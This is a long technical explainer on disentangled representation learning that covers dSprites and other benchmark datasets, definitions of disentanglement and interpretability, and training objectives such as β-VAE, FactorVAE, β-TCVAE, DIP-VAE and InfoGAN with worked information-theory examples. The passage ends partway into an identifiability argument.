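# Disentangled representation learning and whether it makes neural networks easier to interpret

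## What a disentangled representation is

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims for neural networks that keep the separate properties of an input in separate parts of their representation, such as an object's size in one number and its position in others. A representation, or code, is the list of numbers that a network computes to stand for an input. The properties that varied when the data was produced, such as shape, size or lighting, are called generative factors. A single number in the code is called a latent variable, or latent, when the model treats it as a hidden cause of the data. A representation is disentangled if each latent responds to at most one generative factor. It is entangled if each latent mixes several factors. Many researchers in the field also hold that disentangled codes are easier for people to interpret. This is a separate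 claim, because a network could recover every factor without its code being easier to interpret.

The usual first example is *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a set of 737,280 images that each show one white shape on a black background. Five things vary: the shape (square, ellipse or heart), its size (six steps), its rotation (40 steps), and its horizontal and vertical position (32 steps each). Every combination appears once. The documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white, so five numbers are enough to redraw any of the 4,096-pixel images.

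One code for these images stores shape, size, rotation, horizontal position x and vertical position y. Another stores the same first three numbers but replaces x and y with their sum, x + y, and their difference, x − y. Both codes hold the same information, since you can work out x and y from the sum and the difference. But the first code is disentangled and the second is not, because sliding the heart to the right changes only x in the first code but changes both the sum and the difference in the second.

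Researchers usually inspect a code with a latent traversal, which *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) describes. They feed an image to the network to get its latents, move one latent in small steps from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and draw the picture the network produces at each step. With the separated code, the pictures for one latent show the heart only sliding sideways. With the sum-and-difference code, the heart moves diagonally. With a worse mixture, it would also grow and turn as it moved.

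Trained networks give less tidy rows. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) compared the variational autoencoder (VAE), the standard network in this field, with a modified version on these shapes. In the modified version, one latent followed horizontal position, one vertical position and one size, while two shared rotation. None of these latents represented shape. In the ordinary VAE, one latent followed rotation and every other latent mixed at least two factors. Burgess and colleagues found something similar with a simpler picture, a blurry blob that only changes position. The ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, and at some points a small change in a latent made the blob jump or produced two blobs.

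### Autoencoders and information

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image x into a short code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an image x̂:

z = encoder(x),  x̂ = decoder(z)

Training adjusts both until x̂ resembles x. In a VAE the encoder gives a small probability distribution for each latent, with a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. After training, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, explain, researchers usually take the means as the representation. Training maximises

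E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over latents for the image x, and E is the average over draws from it. The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder, given the latents, makes the original image probable. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q(z | x) is from the prior p(z) and is zero only when they match. The prior is normally a set of independent bell curves with mean 0 and spread 1. If the encoder gave exactly those curves for every image, the penalty would be zero, but the latents would carry no information about the image. The penalty therefore limits how much information the latents can carry, while the reconstruction term favors carrying more. The formula has no term for generative factors, so if a VAE separates them, it does so as a side effect.

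Two quantities from information theory make "carry information" exact. The entropy of a variable v is the uncertainty about its value:

H(v) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally likely values, hence an entropy of 5 bits; shape, with three, has about 1.6. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(v; z) = H(v) − H(v | z)

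A latent that records x exactly has 5 bits of mutual information with x and none with y. A latent that records x + y has only about 0.7 bits with each, although x + y and x − y together still determine both. This kind of entanglement preserves all the information but spreads it across the latents, so no single latent carries much information about any one factor.

### The standard test images

Experimenters need to know the factors to check whether a code matches them, so dSprites and a few other artificial image sets dominate the field. Shapes3D, from Burgess and Kim's *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018), has 480,000 rendered scenes that vary in the hues of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and shape, and the orientation. For MPI3D, Gondal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, had a robot arm move 3D-printed objects in front of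 three cameras. This gave 1,036,800 photographs with seven factors, and they added two simulated copies of the set. Cars3D has 17,568 renderings of cars, covering 183 models from 24 angles and 4 camera elevations, according to *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024). (Gondal and colleagues give 199 models, but only 183 fits the number of images.) SmallNORB has 48,600 images of 50 toys under 6 lighting conditions, from 9 elevations and 18 angles. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits widely used in early deep learning, has labels for the digit but not for slant or stroke thickness, so experimenters can't score a code for it in the same way.

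Except for MNIST, these datasets are complete grids, in which every combination of factor values occurs equally often, so the factors are statistically independent. Factors in real-world data seldom are (large animals tend to have thick legs), so a method that succeeds on a grid has only succeeded on what should be the easy case.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were looking for codes with independent components before deep learning. In 1989 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow and two colleagues proposed a way to search for what are now called factorial codes, which lose no information and have statistically independent components. Their method minimises the sum of the components' individual entropies. This sum is never less than the entropy of the whole code, and the two are equal only when the components are independent. The difference between them is the total correlation, which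 later training methods penalise directly.

*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) pursued the same goal by training the units of a code against a set of predictors. Each predictor learns to predict one unit's value from all the other units, while training pushes that unit towards values that the predictor gets wrong. If no predictor can do better than chance, the units are independent. Unlike earlier methods, this one could in principle remove nonlinear as well as linear redundancy.

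Independent component analysis (ICA) went at the problem from the side of the sources. Its linear form assumes that the observed signals x are a weighted mixture of unknown independent sources s, as when several microphones each pick up several voices:

x = Ms

The task is to find a matrix that undoes M. This works if the sources are independent and do not follow bell curves, although it cannot recover their order or scale. Linear ICA could untangle the sum-and-difference code above but not the dSprites pixels, because moving a heart across a picture is not the same as adding weighted images together. For this reason, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, doubted that a linear transformation could connect the true factors of complex data with what a camera records.

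The review by Bengio and colleagues did much to set the field's agenda. It distinguished disentangling from the older goal of invariance, which means making features insensitive to whatever does not matter for the task. Researchers seldom know in advance what will matter. Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, give the example of faces: a program that recognises expressions should ignore a person's identity, but a program that recognises people needs it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that a learner should separate as many factors as it can and discard as little information as is practical. Their argument was about classifiers reusing a representation for new tasks, not about people interpreting it.

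Most early methods needed some prior knowledge of the factors, and the few that didn't worked only on toy data. Around 2016, two new methods, InfoGAN and β-VAE, learned from larger sets of unlabelled images.

### Two definitions

Disentanglement has no agreed definition. Informally, a representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one latent. Whitney (2016) illustrates this in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* with videos of a room. Flipping the light switch changes every pixel, but it changes only one number in a code that has an entry for whether the lights are on.

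This definition leaves open what counts as a factor and whether "one latent" is meant strictly. Rotation, for example, is hard to represent with one latent. An angle returns to its start after a full turn, so a single number for it must jump somewhere, while a pair of numbers (the cosine and sine of the angle) can change smoothly. The two rotation latents in the β-VAE experiment seem to have been such a pair, which violates the definition if it is read strictly but satisfies it if the only requirement is that no latent mix factors. The definition also assumes that the list of factors is known, and Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can recover the list from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the model and the data.

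Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, tried to improve the definition by starting from changes instead of properties. Their example is a grid world with one object that can move left, right, up or down and shift its colour around a colour wheel. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. These changes can be repeated, combined and undone, so they form a mathematical group, G. This group splits into three subgroups, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour shifts, and a change from one subgroup doesn't affect what the other two change.

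The definition then makes two demands on the map f from states of the world w to codes. First, changing the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then making a corresponding change to the code:

f(g · w) = g · f(w)  for every change g in G

Second, the code must split into parts so that each subgroup acts on its own part and leaves the rest fixed. For two subgroups and two parts v₁ and v₂, this means

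(g₁, g₂) · (v₁, v₂) = (g₁ · v₁, g₂ · v₂)

A part may contain several latents, so the cosine and sine pair is allowed. A stricter, linear version requires every change to act on the code as a matrix multiplication. Placing each of the grid world's three properties on its own circle meets this requirement, because each step is then a small rotation of one circle.

Under this definition, rotations of a solid object in three dimensions cannot be disentangled into turns about three axes, because the order of the turns matters. A quarter turn about one axis and then another leaves the object facing differently from the same turns in the opposite order. Whether a representation is disentangled also depends on how the transformations are split into subgroups. The sum-and-difference code is entangled if horizontal and vertical moves count as two subgroups, but disentangled if all movement counts as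 one subgroup and colour as another, since any pair of axes for position will then do. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural split and leave finding it to future work.

This omission makes the definition much less useful to anyone who has only a set of images. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that a learner has to act on its surroundings to acquire such a representation. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) provides a way to measure the linear version. Most experimental work still uses the informal definition and data whose factors were specified in advance.

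### What "interpretable" could mean

Burgess and colleagues describe a disentangled representation as "factorised and often interpretable", and the β-VAE paper states in the first sentence of its abstract that its goal is an interpretable representation. Neither paper reports an experiment in which people had to interpret anything. The claim that disentangled representations are interpretable has at least three possible meanings, and one has to choose between them before testing it.

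The most modest claim is that people can look at what a latent does and say what it stands for. An experimenter could test this by showing several people the same traversals and checking whether their answers agree. This should be easy on dSprites, because its images were generated from factors that already had names. It is harder on richer data. When Burgess and colleagues trained their model on pictures of chairs, they found it unclear what the separate axes should correspond to, though each traversal seemed to change only one or a few recognisable features, such as viewing angle or leg style.

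Whitney uses a more demanding version, in which a representation is interpretable if a person can predict how a change in the input would affect the code, and how a change in the code would affect the input. Anyone can picture a scene after a chair in it has turned by 90 degrees, but hardly anyone can picture what an ordinary autoencoder would draw after a change to one of its latents. A researcher can test for interpretability in this sense by asking people for predictions and counting how many are correct. A person might do well on this test without having a word for the latent in question.

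The last version is that disentanglement should make explanations of a model's decisions shorter or truer. Higgins and colleagues come close to it in the β-VAE paper, where they reason that separated factors let even a very simple classifier work well, and treat that simplicity as interpretability. Suppose a program sorts dSprites images by whether the shape lies in the left half. In the separated code, its rule needs only x. In the sum-and-difference code it needs two latents, and in a thoroughly mixed code perhaps all of them. But a short explanation can still be partly false, as "the model decided by size" would be if the latent labeled "size" also shifted a little with shape.

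A latent can succeed on one of these counts and fail on the others, and disentanglement alone does not ensure success on any of them. Whitney imagines a model of share prices whose best independent latent blends public opinion, consumer confidence and guesses about the next interest-rate rise. That latent might be a true factor of the market and still be harder to interpret than three cruder numbers with familiar names. An entangled latent can also be easy to interpret. The sum x + y is entangled by the informal definition, but most people who saw its traversal would call it diagonal position and would easily predict where the heart goes next.

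## How training objectives encourage separate factors

An ordinary VAE separates factors only as a side effect, and it often mixes them. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups changed the training objective so that models trained on unlabelled images would separate factors more often. Most altered the VAE's penalty, and one added a reward to a different kind of image generator.

### β-VAE

The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues differs from the VAE by a single number, β, which multiplies the penalty:

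E[log p(x | z)] − β KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE, and a larger β makes the penalty count for more against reconstruction. For one latent with mean μ and spread σ, the divergence from the prior's bell curve is

½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The KL penalty grows when the encoder moves a latent's mean away from 0 or its spread away from 1. The encoder can't pass on information about an image without doing this, so every detail it encodes adds to the penalty. A latent with mean 2 and spread 0.1 adds 3.8 nats (a nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). At β = 4, the same latent adds 15.2 nats.

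Higgins and colleagues arrived at this objective from a constraint. They looked for the most accurate reconstructions among encoders whose divergence from the prior stays below some limit ε. The standard way to handle such a limit is to subtract the excess over it, multiplied by a constant:

E[log p(x | z)] − β ( KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) − ε )

For a given β, the product βε doesn't depend on the networks, so leaving it out doesn't change which networks are best. A larger β corresponds to a tighter limit. The best β depends on the data and the architecture, so researchers can't calculate it in advance. If some images have labels, they can train with several values of β and score the results. Otherwise they have to judge traversals by eye.

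Higgins and colleagues chose very different values of β: 4 for the dSprites shapes, 5 for chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Part of the difference arises because the reconstruction term is summed over pixels and the penalty over latents. They therefore suggest multiplying β by the number of latents and dividing by the number of pixel values. The values still vary widely after this adjustment, with 4 becoming about 0.01 and 250 about 0.65.

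Burgess and colleagues explain why a heavier penalty helps by treating each latent as a noisy channel. The encoder sends μ, and the random draw adds noise of size σ. Under a heavy penalty, the noise is wide and the means lie close together, so the distributions for different images overlap, and the decoder often receives a value that could equally have come from another image. This adds little reconstruction error if the two images look nearly the same. Training therefore places similar images next to each other, and small steps along a latent produce small changes in the picture. On their images of a moving blob, a β-VAE with β = 150 represented position with two smooth latents, while the ordinary VAE used four discontinuous ones.

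Higgins and colleagues found that separation first improves and then worsens as β rises. If β is too low, the code has ample capacity and no pressure to use it economically. If β is so high that the code can't hold all the factors, the network combines several of them in one latent. Well before that point, reconstructions blur and factors that change only a few pixels start to disappear from the code.

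### Raising the capacity step by step

To study which factors disappear when divergence is limited, Burgess and colleagues gave a decoder the true dSprites factors in place of an encoder's output, with an adjustable amount of noise on each one. They then slowly raised the total divergence it could use from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the network transmitted only horizontal and vertical position, in equal amounts, and drew blurry shapes in the right place. It began transmitting size at about 6 nats. By 15.4 nats the drawings also had the correct shape, and by 23.8 nats the correct rotation.

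This order follows from how the reconstruction term measures error. If a heart is a few pixels out of place, much of its outline is wrong, while a heart turned by a few degrees still covers mostly the same pixels. An additional nat of divergence improves β-VAE's objective only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than β nats. Encoding position meets this condition at high values of β, but encoding rotation meets it only when β is lower.

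They then built this gradual release into training. Their objective, which Locatello and colleagues call AnnealedVAE, has a target C for the divergence:

E[log p(x | z)] − γ | KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) − C |

The absolute value penalises a divergence below C as well as one above it. The weight γ was 1,000, enough to hold the divergence close to the target. C started at zero, where the objective matches β-VAE's with β = γ, and rose steadily to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps (50 nats for CelebA). The idea is that the network first learns position under a tight limit and then, as the limit loosens, encodes each new factor in an unused latent.

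This worked well on a coloured version of dSprites: separate latents followed vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three more followed colour, and the remaining two stayed unused. By eye, the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals and lacked β-VAE's blur. However, the paper's evidence consists of traversals, with no scores over repeated runs. The method also requires choosing a schedule instead of β. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-made schedule is hard to control and may hurt separation on other datasets. In place of the schedule, it uses a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise in many small steps.

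### The three parts of the penalty

β-VAE's blur has a more exact explanation, which comes from averaging the penalty over the whole dataset and splitting the result. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over all N images, so that a draw from q(z) means picking an image at random, encoding it and drawing a code:

q(z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(z | xₙ)

Write q(zⱼ) for the distribution of the j-th latent alone. The prior treats the latents as independent, so p(z) is the product of the separate p(zⱼ). The logarithm inside the Kullback–Leibler divergence then splits into three, because the added terms cancel:

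log [ q(z | x) / p(z) ] = log [ q(z | x) / q(z) ] + log [ q(z) / Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ] + log [ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) / Πⱼ p(zⱼ) ]

Averaging both sides over the images and their codes gives

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

The first part is the mutual information between images and codes, and the second is the total correlation of the code across the dataset. The third adds up how far each latent's distribution, taken separately, is from its Gaussian prior.

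In *ELBO Surgery*, Hoffman and Johnson (2016) separated the mutual information from the rest. (ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the usual name for the VAE objective.) In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) then split the remainder into total correlation and the per-latent mismatch, and argued that β-VAE succeeds because it penalizes total correlation.

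Two latents are enough to see how the parts trade off. Suppose that over the dataset each latent follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that together they form a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. Their total correlation (separate entropies minus joint entropy) comes to

TC = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.8, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.64), or about 0.51 nats. For independent latents it is zero. If the encoder's noise has variance 0.1 in each latent, the average penalty is 2.30 nats whether or not the latents are correlated, because it is calculated one latent at a time. With correlated latents, 1.79 nats of the penalty are information about the image and 0.51 are total correlation, while with independent latents all 2.30 are information about the image. The per-latent mismatch is zero in both cases.

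Under a fixed limit on the penalty, an independent code can therefore give the decoder more information about the image. β-VAE favours independence indirectly in this way, although its formula never compares two latents. With β = 4, the correlated code's penalty is 9.2, of which 7.2 is for information about the image and 2.0 is for dependence between the latents. The encoder can reduce the penalty by making the latents independent, but also by adding noise, which gives the decoder less information. The decoder then receives codes that fit several slightly different images, and its safest output is roughly their average, which is blurry.

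Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, measured reconstruction error on dSprites. The error per pixel was 0.0017 for the ordinary VAE, 0.0032 for a β-VAE with β = 4 and 0.0113 with β = 60. At β = 60 the latents were well separated, but every shape the network produced looked like a hazy blob.

Hoffman and Johnson also point out that the mutual information can't exceed log N, the information needed to tell N images apart. For dSprites this limit is 13.5 nats, but Burgess and colleagues' decoder needed 23.8 nats before it drew the rotation correctly. The decoder's inputs were independent, so their total correlation was zero, and at least 10 of those nats must have been per-latent mismatch. Shape, for example, takes only three values, and a distribution with three narrow spikes matches a bell curve poorly.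 The "capacity" in AnnealedVAE's schedule is therefore an upper limit on the information in the code, and possibly a loose one.

### FactorVAE

If only total correlation has to fall, an obvious remedy is to leave the VAE objective alone and add a separate penalty on dependence. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, did this in FactorVAE:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) − γ TC(z)

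The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary VAE. The third is a penalty of γ per nat of total correlation, so in the example above it is 0.51γ for the correlated code and zero for the independent code. The objective penalizes information about the image no more than a VAE does.

TC(z) is hard to compute because q(z) is a mixture of one bell curve per image, so finding its value at a single point takes a pass through the whole dataset. Sampling takes much less computation. Encoding a batch of images and drawing a code for each gives samples from q(z). Shuffling each latent separately across another such batch gives samples from the product of the separate q(zⱼ), in which the latents are independent. For example, if three images have the codes (−1.2, −1.0), (0.1, 0.3) and (1.4, 1.1), shuffling the second latent might give (−1.2, 1.1), (0.1, −1.0) and (1.4, 0.3). Each latent still takes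 the same values, but the two no longer tend to rise together.

Kim and Mnih train a second network, the discriminator, to tell real codes from shuffled ones. It receives a code and outputs D(z), its estimate of the probability that the code is real. For the best possible discriminator, D(z) / (1 − D(z)) equals the ratio between the two distributions, which is exactly what the formula for total correlation requires:

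TC(z) ≈ E[ log ( D(z) / (1 − D(z)) ) ]

where the average is over real codes. In the example with correlation 0.8, an ideal discriminator gives the code (1, 1) a probability of 0.72 of being real and the code (1, −1) a probability of only 0.03, since the two latents seldom have opposite signs. Averaged over real codes, the log-ratio is 0.51. When the latents are independent, real and shuffled codes look the same, D is ½ everywhere, and the estimate is zero.

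Training alternates between the VAE and the discriminator. One step updates the VAE to lower the estimated total correlation of its codes while still reconstructing well, and the next updates the discriminator on the new codes. Adversarial training of two networks is often unstable on images, but here the discriminator receives only about ten numbers at a time, and Kim and Mnih found training stable with batches of 64.

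FactorVAE's discriminator consistently underestimated the true total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the estimate was good enough to train the encoder to reduce total correlation. On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on a disentanglement score that Kim and Mnih designed, against 0.73 for the best β-VAE, with about the same reconstruction error. This supports their explanation of β-VAE's blur. Neither method reliably captured shape, which Kim and Mnih attributed partly to using continuous latents for a factor with three discrete values.

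The extra penalty can, however, make a VAE worse at assigning probabilities to images. On dSprites, the best-separated FactorVAE had a lower log-likelihood (−51.9) than the best-separated β-VAE (−46.1) or an ordinary VAE (−43.3). On the Shapes3D scenes, FactorVAE did better than β-VAE.

Kim and Mnih also tested a variant that penalises the distance between q(z) and the prior. In the split above, this adds weight to both the per-latent mismatch and total correlation. The variant separated factors somewhat less well. They suggest this may be because independence is what matters, and the bell curve is only one arbitrary distribution that independent latents can follow.

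A low total correlation doesn't guarantee a useful code. If the encoder ignores the image and always outputs the prior, the latents are perfectly independent but carry no information. If all latents but one collapse in this way, they are still independent, but the remaining latent may mix every factor. A total correlation penalty is therefore only useful alongside a reconstruction term that keeps information in the code.

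### β-TCVAE

Chen, Li and colleagues reached almost the same objective independently and gave each part of the penalty its own weight:

E[log p(x | z)] − α I(x; z) − β TC(z) − γ Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

Their method, β-TCVAE, keeps α = γ = 1 and changes only β. As *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) notes, this objective is the same as FactorVAE's with FactorVAE's γ set to β − 1, because the VAE's own penalty already contains the total correlation once. Several other methods differ only in the weights, including the earlier adversarial autoencoder, which drops the penalty on mutual information between the input and the latent code.

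| Method | Weight on mutual information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on per-latent mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

β-TCVAE differs from FactorVAE in how it estimates total correlation. It estimates q(z) from the current batch of M images instead of using a discriminator. Simply averaging q(z | x) over a random batch usually gives a value close to zero unless the batch includes the image that the code came from, because a code drawn for one image usually has almost no probability under the distributions of the others. Kim and Mnih also tried a batch average, and even with 10,000 images it gave negative estimates of total correlation, which can never be below zero.

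β-TCVAE always includes the code's own image in the batch and corrects for this with a smaller weight:

log q(z) ≈ log [ (1 / NM) Σₘ q(z | xₘ) ]

The same formula, applied to one latent at a time, estimates each q(zⱼ). The estimate of log q(z) is too low on average. In the extreme case where no two images' distributions overlap, the estimate of q(z) is M times too small. But the method needs no second network and adds no setting to tune. Chen and colleagues also derive a version whose estimate of q(z) is right on average.

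When Chen and colleagues removed the mutual information term (α = 0), the results did not change significantly. β-VAE's problem therefore seems to come from penalizing mutual information more than a standard VAE does, and penalizing it less than a standard VAE seems to help little. In their traversals of chairs, β-TCVAE captured two properties that β-VAE did not, the chair's material and the rotation of swivel legs. Both are subtle, and Chen and colleagues think a code needs more information about the image to represent them.

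Chen and colleagues also tested whether more independent latents are better disentangled. For each value of β, they trained 40 networks from different random starting points and compared the average total correlation with the average disentanglement score. Settings with lower total correlation had clearly higher scores for β-TCVAE, but the relation was weaker for β-VAE. These are averages, and individual runs with the same β could still turn out badly. Real photographs were also harder. On CelebA, β-TCVAE found 15 attributes, but the paper's captions list some as sharing a latent, such as moustache with glasses and smile with shadow, so those latents are entangled by the informal definition.

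### DIP-VAE

Kumar and colleagues pursued the same goal with a simpler method. They reasoned that if an ordinary VAE were trained perfectly, the overall distribution of codes q(z) would match the prior and the latents would be independent. Because actual training falls short of this, their DIP-VAE (for "disentangled inferred prior") adds a penalty on the distance between q(z) and the prior. It compares only covariances, to avoid estimating whole distributions. The covariance of two latents measures how much they vary together linearly, and the covariance of a latent with itself is its variance. Under the prior, every variance is 1 and every other covariance is 0.

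The covariance of the codes has two sources:

Cov[z] = E[Σ(x)] + Cov[μ(x)]

The matrix Σ(x) holds the variances of the encoder's noise for image x. This noise is independent from latent to latent, so the first term affects only the variances, and any covariance between different latents must come from the means μ(x). Kumar and colleagues made two versions of the method. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the means alone, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the complete codes. With K for the chosen covariance matrix, both maximise

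VAE objective − λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Kᵢⱼ² − λ₂ Σᵢ (Kᵢᵢ − 1)²

The λ₁ term pushes the covariances between different latents towards zero. On its own, it could be reduced by shrinking all the means towards zero, which also shrinks their covariances. The λ₂ term counteracts this by pulling each variance towards 1. For the two latents with correlation 0.8, the first sum is 0.8² counted twice, or 1.28. The second sum is zero for DIP-VAE-II, because the complete codes have variance 1, and 0.02 for DIP-VAE-I, because the means alone have variance 0.9.

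The two versions suit different data. DIP-VAE-I requires the mean of every latent to vary, so every latent has to carry information. If a network has ten latents and the images have five factors, it may split one factor over several latents. DIP-VAE-II lets a latent reach variance 1 through noise alone, so unneeded latents can stay unused. DIP-VAE-II did better on dSprites, which has few factors. DIP-VAE-I had almost the same reconstruction error there as an ordinary VAE (0.0018 per pixel), but its traversals were less cleanly separated than those of the blurry β-VAE with β = 60. Kumar and colleagues recommend DIP-VAE-I for CelebA, where the factors far outnumber the latents.

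The DIP-VAE paper's comparison with β-VAE also helps explain blurry reconstructions. Both methods pull the covariance of the codes towards the prior's. β-VAE acts on each image separately, pushing each mean towards 0 and each noise variance towards 1, which in the limit makes the code the same for every image. DIP-VAE's additional penalty applies to the dataset as a whole, so individual codes can stay precise and far apart as long as their overall covariance is close to the prior's.

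Covariance is a weaker test than total correlation. In the sum-and-difference code for a shape whose x and y are independent and evenly spread, the covariance of x + y and x − y is the variance of x minus the variance of y, which is zero. But the two latents are still dependent, because when x + y is at its maximum, x and y are both at their maximums and x − y must be zero. Their total correlation is about 0.31 nats if positions vary continuously. FactorVAE's penalty would detect this dependence, but DIP-VAE's extra terms would not if the two latents were scaled to variance 1. On dSprites, Kumar and colleagues also penalised third moments, which measure lopsidedness, but these are zero here too. If the latents are jointly bell-shaped, the two tests are equivalent, because uncorrelated latents are then always independent.

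### InfoGAN

InfoGAN came slightly earlier than the VAE methods and works in the opposite direction. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN* (Xi Chen, not the Ricky Chen of β-TCVAE), began with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN has no encoder. Its generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real one from the dataset. The two train against each other on

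V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where D is adjusted to raise this quantity and G to lower it. The generator's images become realistic as a result, but nothing in the formula says how it should use its input. Each random number may affect every property of the image a little, or have no visible effect at all.

InfoGAN splits the input in two. Most of it remains plain noise z. A few numbers, the input codes c, are meant to control recognisable properties. To make sure that they have some visible effect, the objective includes a reward for mutual information between c and the generated image:

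V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c))

The generator minimises this, so the minus sign makes high mutual information an advantage. Computing the mutual information exactly would require P(c | x), the true probability of each input code given the image x that came out, and for a deep network nobody can calculate that. Chen and colleagues therefore train an auxiliary network Q that looks at a generated image and guesses which c went in. Its guess Q(c | x) takes the place of the true probability. By the definition of mutual information,

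I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x) = H(c) + E[log P(c | x)]

The average of log P(c | x) is larger than the average of log Q(c | x) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q, which is never negative. It follows that

I(c; x) ≥ E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c)

The right-hand side is a lower bound that is easy to compute. The experimenters draw a code, generate an image from it and check how much probability Q gives to that code. Raising the bound improves Q's predictions and also changes the generator so that the code is easier to infer from the image. The entropy H(c) is constant because the experimenters choose the distribution of c. Q shares nearly all its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation to training.

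For MNIST, Chen and colleagues used one input code with ten equally likely categories, two continuous codes between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables. In a test with the ten-way code alone, the bound would be zero if Q guessed at random and couldn't exceed the code's entropy, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats. The bound quickly rose to 2.30, so Q could identify the category of a generated image almost without error. In an ordinary GAN with a Q network attached but no reward to the generator for raising the bound, the generated images contained little information about the code.

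In the full model, the categories largely corresponded to the ten digits, although training used no labels. When each category was matched to a digit, Q classified images with a 5 percent error rate. One continuous code controlled the digit's slant and the other its width. The images remained sensible when these codes were set to −2 and 2, outside the range used in training.

The bound alone can't explain this result, because it rewards any arrangement of codes that Q can recover from the image. For example, a generator could let one code control lean plus width and the other lean minus width, and Q would recover both just as well. The formula also doesn't require a category to contain only one digit. The experimenters knew beforehand that ten was the right number of categories for MNIST.

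When Kim and Mnih repeated the experiment, the results varied between runs. In the five runs they show, changing the continuous codes sometimes changed the digit as well as its style, and some categories of the ten-way code overlapped. Changing only the noise often changed the digit too. When they used three continuous codes instead of two, those codes held more information about the digit. The discriminator eventually broke down in every run, and a more stable type of GAN fixed this but not the other problems. On dSprites, the more stable version learned size and little else, and it tended to encode position in a code meant for shape. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that they did not tune the architecture much, and GANs are sensitive to it.

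### Two kinds of mutual information

InfoGAN separates factors by raising mutual information, while β-VAE does so under a heavier penalty on it. The two methods don't contradict each other because, as Kim and Mnih point out, they involve mutual information between different pairs of variables. In β-VAE, it is between a real image and the code that the encoder computes for that image. In InfoGAN, it is between an input code drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the image that the generator makes from that code.

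An encoder under a light penalty can pack every detail of an image into its latents in any arrangement, so the objective has to limit how much information they carry. A generator, by contrast, can make realistic images from noise alone, so the objective has to reward it for using c. InfoGAN's codes are few and have fixed entropy, which already limits how much information they can carry. The ten-way code can carry at most 2.30 nats, and the rest of the image's content has to come from the noise or the other codes.

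One model can combine the two aims. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) trains a GAN with InfoGAN's reward and a penalty on the total correlation of the codes that Q infers from generated images. It estimates the total correlation with a FactorVAE-style discriminator.

Other later methods keep one of these original objectives and add structure to the code or the generator. FactorQVAE, from *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), restricts each latent to one of a fixed number of values and keeps FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation.

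## When mathematics guarantees that the factors can be recovered

Penalties on total correlation push latents towards independence, but independent latents need not be the true factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent, continuous factors there are infinitely many ways to mix them all into new variables with the same joint distribution. A model built on the mixed variables produces the same images with the same probabilities. A code that is disentangled with respect to one set of variables is entangled with respect to the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which set generated the images.

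Two factors are enough to see how this works. Suppose an image depends on size s₁ and brightness s₂, which follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (s₁ − s₂) / √2,  u₂ = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

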